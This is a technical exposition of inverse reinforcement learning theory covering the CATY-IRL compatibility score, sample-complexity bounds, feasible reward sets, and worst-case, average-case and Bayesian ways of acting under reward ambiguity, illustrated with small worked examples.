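CATY-IRL avoids the lower bound of one query per state because it needs only the expert's average return, not the expert's action in every state. In the example with a million states, a few thousand recordings will almost certainly miss the one deviation, but this changes the score by only a millionth.

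By Hoeffding's inequality, 8H² log(4N/δ)/ε² expert recordings are enough for a list of N rewards between −1 and 1. The paper has 2 instead of 8, which would be correct for rewards between 0 and 1. With H = 10 steps, an error of ε = 1 on returns between −10 and 10, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,500 recordings for one reward and 9,000 for a thousand, regardless of the number of states.

Testing every possible reward takes more data. The table compares the tabular rates from the previous section with the rates Lazzati and colleagues prove for linear problems, and omits logarithmic factors.

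| Setting | Expert recordings | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Table of states and actions | (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Same, but rewards linear in d features | (H³d/ε²) × log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Linear MDP with d features | (H³d/ε²) × log(1/δ) | (H⁵d/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) |

The last row does not contain S, so it also applies to continuous states. With 20 features and the same horizon and accuracy as above, it gives about 60,000 recordings and 46 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. One drawback of the linear model is the higher power of H.

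If the estimated scores are within ε of the true ones, only rewards whose true score is within ε of the threshold can be misclassified. A user can raise the threshold by ε to keep every good reward, or lower it by ε to exclude every bad one. With a threshold of ε, CATY-IRL accepts every feasible reward with high probability, and any infeasible reward it accepts has a true score of at most 2ε.

Lazzati and colleagues also adapt the score to fixed datasets, where the best possible return depends on the unknown dynamics. Their algorithm for this case, CATY-OFF-IRL, computes the lowest and highest scores a reward could have, using the same best-case and worst-case planning as IRLO. Rewards whose highest possible score is zero form the sub-feasible set, and those whose lowest possible score is zero form the super-feasible set.

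A positive threshold makes the bitter lesson less severe. With only the expert's recordings, the reward that adds 0.3 for staying in L has a score between 0 and 0.3, so a threshold of 0.3 accepts it even in the worst case. The same threshold accepts other rewards that the expert does not quite maximise, so the user gets more variety but less accuracy. CATY-OFF-IRL needs data on every state-action pair that the second agent can reach, so it does not extend to very large state spaces, even if they are linear.

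### What a low score does and does not establish

Every degenerate reward, including the zero reward, has a score of zero, because all policies have the same return under it and the expert cannot fall short. CATY-IRL therefore accepts these rewards at any threshold, up to estimation error. Grading makes the problem learnable. In the example where one deviation collapsed the feasible set, it also restores the informative rewards that the exact test had excluded, but it does not remove the degenerate ones.

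Scale is a further difficulty, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number without changing which policies it favours. The third reward in the muffin table has a score of 2. Dividing it by 200 gives −0.005, −0.005 and 0.005, with a score of 0.01. This matches the score of the nearly correct reward, although the scaled reward still ranks soup first. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the candidates have comparable scales. Requiring rewards to lie between −1 and 1 does not ensure this, because it sets only an upper limit on scale.

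For non-negative rewards, Lazzati and colleagues consider using the ratio J^E(r)/J*(r) instead of the difference. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the ratio, but adding a constant does. Adding 1 to the third reward gives 0, 0 and 2, with a ratio of 0. Adding another 100 gives 100, 100 and 102, with a ratio of 0.98, which looks like an excellent fit. Lazzati and colleagues prefer the difference because it is easier to analyse and more common in reinforcement learning.

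Dividing the expert's shortfall by the gap between the best and worst possible returns would remove both problems. The third reward would then score 1, the worst possible, and rescaling or shifting it would not change that score. A degenerate reward would have no score, because the fraction would be 0/0, and small estimation errors could completely change the scores of nearly degenerate rewards. The learner would again need a minimum gap below which it does not score a reward, a choice that margin methods also require.

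Two extensions of the score do penalise the zero reward, because each makes an extra assumption about the expert. The first assumes that the expert's loss lies between known limits L and U. The score is then the distance between the expert's shortfall and this range, so every degenerate reward scores L. If L is 0.5, a learner with a threshold below 0.5 will reject the zero reward. Such limits are rarely known, because they describe how badly the expert does on a reward that nobody has identified yet.

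The second extension covers an entropy-regularised expert, which receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. In the muffin example, with a temperature of 1, an agent with zero reward would do best by choosing at random, which earns a bonus of log 3. An expert that always takes the muffin gets no bonus, so the zero reward scores about 1.1.

Observing the expert in several environments helps with conflicting rewards, as it does for the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues suggest looking for a reward whose worst score across the environments is small. In the two rooms, the imitation reward of 1 for moving in L and staying in R has a score of zero. Suppose the actions swap effects and the expert still heads for R from L. The expert then earns nothing under this reward, while an agent that chose "move" in L forever would earn 2. The imitation reward therefore scores 2 in the second environment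 and fails, but the zero reward scores zero in both and passes.

A reward with a low score can also be unsafe to optimise. The fourth reward in the muffin table scores only 0.01, but an agent that maximises it will serve soup, which the expert values at 2 less than the muffin. Feasible rewards have a similar problem when other policies tie or nearly tie with the expert's.

### Whether the feasible set is only a theoretical tool

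Lazzati and colleagues give a second reason for preferring compatibility. The feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output all of them. They conclude that this limits the framework to "a mere theoretical tool". They add that even an algorithm that could output the set would not provide an efficient way to search it for a particular reward.

This claim is too strong for problems with a manageable number of states, because a computer can store the inequalities that describe the set, test a reward against them and search for the best reward that satisfies them. Ng and Russell's program did this in 2000. Lazzati and colleagues themselves provide a fast membership test in *Offline Inverse RL*, which gives the same kind of yes-or-no answer as CATY-IRL. The set of rewards that CATY-IRL accepts is also infinite.

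The two frameworks are also closer than the criticism suggests. Kim and colleagues' constraint for a single imperfect demonstrator is equivalent to capping the compatibility score at the stated limit on the demonstrator's loss. The score is convex in the reward, because the best return is a maximum of linear functions of the reward and the expert's return is linear. The rewards below any threshold therefore form a convex set. CATY-IRL can only evaluate the rewards it is given, but a learner can also search the graded set, for example for the reward with the largest margin over a poor baseline policy, as Kim and colleagues did in 2026.

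The criticism is much stronger when there are very many states. The list of inequalities is then too long to write down, and the lower bound implies that learning the exact set may require a query in almost every state. Tolerating small losses removes the need for so many queries, and CATY-IRL can do the remaining estimation in linear MDPs. The evidence for this is mathematical, as Lazzati and colleagues did not test CATY-IRL in experiments. They acknowledge that the linear MDP assumptions are too strong for many real applications.

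## Acting when many rewards remain possible

An agent has to follow some policy even when feasible rewards disagree about which policy is best. In the two rooms, for example, a reward of 1 for being in R and a reward of 1 for imitating the expert are both feasible. Once "move" and "stay" swap effects, an agent maximizing the first reward goes to R, while an agent maximizing the second settles in L, wherever it starts.

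The table shows how much return each policy loses from L, compared with the best policy for the reward in question.

| Policy after the swap | Loss if the reward is 1 in R | Loss if the reward is 1 for imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in L | 1 | 0 |
| Go to R and remain there | 0 | 2 |

### When any feasible reward would do

Metelli and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target, meaning that the policy the expert would follow in the target is optimal under that reward. They thought a learner that sees the expert only in the source could not avoid this assumption.

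The condition is very strong if rewards can depend on actions. The imitation reward is always feasible in the source environment, and in any other environment it makes the expert's source policy the only optimal one. The condition can therefore hold only if the expert would choose the same actions in the target as in the source, in which case the agent could copy them.

Even that is not enough. Suppose the only change is that "stay" in L now slips into R 10% of the time. An expert that wants to be in R would still move in L and stay in R. But the degenerate reward from the earlier table, which pays 0.5 for staying in L and gives L and R values of 1 and 2, is no longer feasible, because staying in L once is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.05, while moving is worth 1. For a deterministic expert, the condition requires both environments to have the same degenerate rewards, but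 observing an expert in two environments helps only when those rewards differ.

The condition is easier to meet if rewards depend only on the state. Both before and after the swap, the feasible rewards are those that make R at least as good as L, so the condition holds even though the expert would have to change both of its actions. But in the three-room corridor, the condition fails if room 3 closes, because some feasible rewards then make room 1 the better choice and others room 2. Even when the condition holds, it does not exclude constant rewards.

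A more flexible approach is to ask what the reward will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares data sources with the tasks that will use the learned reward. Ambiguity does not matter for a task if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. Skalse and Abate note that, for planning, the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

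Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test counts even a small loss as a failure. In their example, an agent chooses once between three actions, and two rewards fit the data: (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0). The two rewards have different best actions, so the test fails for any positive Δ. But if Δ is 0.1, an agent that takes the first action loses at most 0.1. They recommend mixing the first two actions equally, which is a mistake because that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ), or about 91% of the time, and loses at most about 0.09.

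### Planning for one reward

The loss ℓ(r, π) = J*(r) − J^π(r) is the return that policy π loses in the new environment if r is the true reward. The learner should minimise this loss under the expert's reward, but knows only that this reward is in the feasible set ℛ. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, sorts existing methods by what they minimise instead.

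Best-case methods plan for any one feasible reward:

min_π min_{r ∈ ℛ} ℓ(r, π).

Choosing a single reward works if it happens to lead to the same behaviour as the expert's reward. Many popular IRL methods take this approach, and some leave the choice to the optimiser's tie-breaking. The margin rules are similar but choose the reward by a heuristic. In the experiments with TRAVEL, sensible heuristics did better than a random choice.

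The main objection is that nothing connects the chosen reward to the true one, and the method does not estimate how much the agent could lose. Read literally, the formula excludes no policy, because the zero reward is feasible and every policy has zero loss under it, which is the minimum.

### Minimising the worst loss

Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

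min_π max_{r ∈ ℛ, −1 ≤ r ≤ 1} ℓ(r, π).

If the expert's reward is in the set, the agent's true loss cannot exceed the resulting value. Lazzati and Metelli call this value the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too high, they advise collecting more data or accepting a weaker guarantee. The zero reward never determines the worst case, because nothing is lost under it.

If the two rewards in the table were the only candidates, the agent could choose at random at the start, settling in L with probability 2/3 and going to R otherwise. It would then lose 2/3 on average under either reward. The possible losses are larger over the full feasible set. Going to R loses 4, the most that any policy can lose with rewards in this range, if the reward is 1 for each of the expert's actions and −1 for the others. Settling in L loses 3 if the reward is −1 for moving in L, 0 for staying in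 L and 1 for either action in R. Even the best random mixture can lose about 1.7 on average.

A rule this cautious may give up a lot of return under plausible rewards to protect against implausible ones. It also depends on the limit on the size of rewards. Without one, the imitation reward could be 1,000 times larger, which would make the loss from going to R 1,000 times larger, and in some problems every policy would have an infinite worst-case loss. The rule's choice also depends on the relative sizes of the rewards. If the imitation reward in the table were a tenth as large, the safest coin would send the agent to L only one time in six.

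The maximum loss may also be hard to compute. Like the compatibility score, the loss is convex in the reward, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set, and there may be far too many corners to check.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves an easier problem than planning. It estimates how much better one given policy is than another under the expert's reward. This difference is linear in the reward, so convex optimisation can find its smallest value, m, and largest value, M, over the feasible set. The safest estimate is the midpoint, (m + M)/2, which is wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

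In an illustration of Rob-ReL, Alice values three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The learner has one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories. Under Alice's true reward, always steering right beats always steering left by 0.39. Given the learner's evidence, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates the midpoint, 0.20, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence does not establish which policy Alice prefers.

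Rob-ReL's guarantee for finite data does not cover an exactly optimal expert, because it requires some reward to satisfy every constraint with some slack. For an optimal expert, the constraint is that the expert's return equals the best possible return, and no reward can make the expert's return exceed it.

### Minimising the average loss

Average-case methods give each reward a weight w(r) and minimise the weighted loss:

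min_π ∫_ℛ w(r) ℓ(r, π) dr.

An agent can minimise its average loss over the possible rewards by computing the average reward and planning for it as usual. The best return under each reward does not depend on the agent's policy, so minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the average return. Because returns are linear in the reward, a policy's average return is its return under the average reward.

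With equal weights on the two rewards in the table, the average reward is 0.5 for "move" in either room, 1 for "stay" in R and 0 for "stay" in L. After the swap, settling in L is worth 1 and going to R is worth 0.5, so the agent settles in L. If the imitation reward were a tenth as large, the agent would go to R.

Choosing the weights is difficult. Without other information, a natural choice is a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. *Generalizing Behavior* shows that this prior favours some policies over others. In its example, an agent in the first of two states can stay or leave. In the second state it has two actions, but both keep it there forever. There are four deterministic policies, so a prior that favoured none of them would make each one optimal for a quarter of the rewards.

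When γ is close to 1, a policy that stays in the first state and would choose action 1 in the second is optimal only if the reward for staying is higher than the reward for action 1, and the reward for action 1 is higher than the reward for action 2. That is one of six equally likely orders, so the policy is optimal for only a sixth of the reward functions. Leaving and then choosing action 1 is optimal for a third. The imbalance can be even greater when rewards depend only on the state. In the original two rooms, an expert that moves at every step is optimal only if both rooms have the same reward, which has probability zero under a uniform prior.

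Whether this should count as a bias is debatable. The second state offers two chances of a high long-run reward and the first offers only one, so expecting most experts to leave the first state seems reasonable. A prior that gives all rewards equal weight generally does not give all policies equal weight, and we cannot choose between the two kinds of equality on the basis of ignorance alone.

### A closed-form average

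*Generalizing Behavior* corrects the imbalance by limiting the values V and penalties ζ from the explicit formula for feasible rewards, rather than the rewards themselves. For each deterministic policy, each value lies between −c and c and each penalty lies between zero and a fixed maximum, so the permitted values and penalties form a box. Converting the box into rewards multiplies its volume by the determinant of I − γP_π. In the original two rooms, the determinant is 0.5 for the expert's policy, 0.25 for always staying and 0.75 for always moving. Choosing c separately for each policy can therefore give every deterministic policy the same volume of rewards.

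The average reward, or centroid, is now easy to find. Positive and negative values balance, so the shaping part of the reward averages to zero. Each penalty averages half its maximum. This leaves zero for the expert's action and the same negative number for every other action. After a shift and a change of scale, the average reward is:

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visits;
- 0 for any other action in such a state;
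- 1/|A| for every action in a state the expert never visits.

If the expert visits every state, this average reward is exactly the imitation reward. *Generalizing Behavior* proves that the expert's old policy is then optimal under the average reward in any new environment, whatever its dynamics and discount factor. So after the swap, an agent that uses this rule settles in L and earns nothing under the reward of 1 in R. By averaging over all the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, the agent ends up copying the expert's actions, which behavioural cloning does without inferring a reward.

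Averaging the feasible rewards removes information about what the expert's actions were meant to achieve. The dynamics affect a feasible reward only through its shaping part, so once the values average to zero, the averaged reward no longer depends on where those actions led.

This result comes from treating positive and negative values symmetrically, not from treating policies equally. When the expert visits every state, the average includes only rewards that make the expert's own policy optimal, so the weight on other policies makes no difference. *Generalizing Behavior* proves more generally that changing the weights on policies affects the average only in unvisited states. The prior treats policies equally only in the source environment and can favour some over others in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli therefore present the prior as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy, without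 claiming that experts' rewards are distributed this way.

If rewards may depend only on the room, averaging gives the opposite answer. The feasible rewards between −1 and 1 then form the triangle described earlier, and their average is −1/3 in L and 1/3 in R. An agent that plans for this reward goes to R after the swap. The useful information comes from assuming that the expert pursues rooms rather than actions.

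A noisy expert leads to much the same result. For an entropy-regularised expert that visits every state, the average reward is proportional to log π(a | s). This is the reward with V = 0 everywhere in the earlier table for an expert that heads for R 88% of the time, and using it also amounts to imitation. In a new environment, the agent may seek out states merely because the expert was more predictable there, since the expert's most likely action earns more in those states. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered this reward and found that it could fail in new environments.

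### Simulations and data

The simulations in *Generalizing Behavior* used 10 × 10 grids with four arrow actions and a fifth action that kept the agent still. In the new grid, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction, and some tests also put certain cells off limits. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli compared an agent that planned for the average reward with a mimic, whose discounted visits to state-action pairs in the new grid were as close as possible to the expert's in the old one.

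The mimic and the average-reward agent behaved similarly, both trying to replay the expert's actions. The mimic gave more weight to states where the expert spent more time, while the average reward treats all visited states equally. Tests with noisy experts gave similar results. The comparison confirms that the average-reward rule imitates the expert, but it cannot show whether imitation achieves what the expert wanted.

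Replaying actions can still lead to the expert's destination. Suppose the expert starts in the middle of the grid, moves three cells to the right and stops. Standing still works as before in the new grid, so an agent can earn 1 per step forever in the final cell after three steps with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, this plan is worth 17.1 and is the best one. With a discount factor of 0.7, it is worth only 1.1. The agent can then get 2.2 by repeatedly pressing "right" in the starting cell, which moves it left, and coming back. It therefore reaches the expert's destination only with the higher discount factor, although the average reward is the same in both cases.

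The method needs little data when the expert is deterministic, because the data only have to include each state that the expert visits. The number of trajectories given by the earlier bound, log(S_E/δ)/p_min, is enough to recover the average reward exactly. This is about 760 in the example with 100 states. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as there are states. Longer trajectories are more likely to include rare states, but each uses more samples.

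Noisy experts require far more data, since the learner has to estimate the probability of each action. For an entropy-regularised expert, the stated bound is

16 log²(4SA/δ) / (p_min π_min ε²)

trajectories, where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action. With four actions, π_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the same example needs about 340 million. The steps of the proof actually give π_min squared, which raises the figure to about 7 billion, although a sharper proof might justify the stated version.

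### Letting the prior choose

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) also minimises the average loss, but its weights change with the evidence. The learner starts with a prior over rewards, multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the noise model that *Generalizing Behavior* attributes to the method, the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* is the value of taking a and then acting optimally. The agent plans for the average reward under the updated probabilities, which the learner approximates by random sampling.

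Demonstrations can rule out rewards that predict the wrong behaviour, including degenerate ones, which predict random choices, but they cannot distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour. In the original two-room example, a wrong action loses 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for being in R or 0.5 for repeating the expert's action, so both rewards predict the same choices for any β. If the learner initially considers the reward for being in R nine times as likely as the other, a million demonstrations will not change that ratio.

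The prior therefore determines what the agent does after the swap. If these are the only two candidates, the expected loss is 0.9 for settling in L and 0.1 for going to R, so the agent goes to R. If the prior odds had been one to nine, it would have settled in L. Both worst-case and average-case methods depend on someone's choice of which rewards to allow and how large they can be, but a Bayesian prior makes this choice explicit and lets the designer include knowledge about the expert. Ramachandran and Amir focused on rewards that depend only on the state, which excludes imitation rewards before the learner receives any data.

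Lazzati and Metelli object that a prior either needs such knowledge or introduces a bias. An average can also hide a serious risk. In the nine-to-one case, the agent that goes to R has an expected loss of only 0.1, but a one-in-ten chance of losing 1. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) generalises the Bayesian approach by replacing the average with a risk measure, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes.
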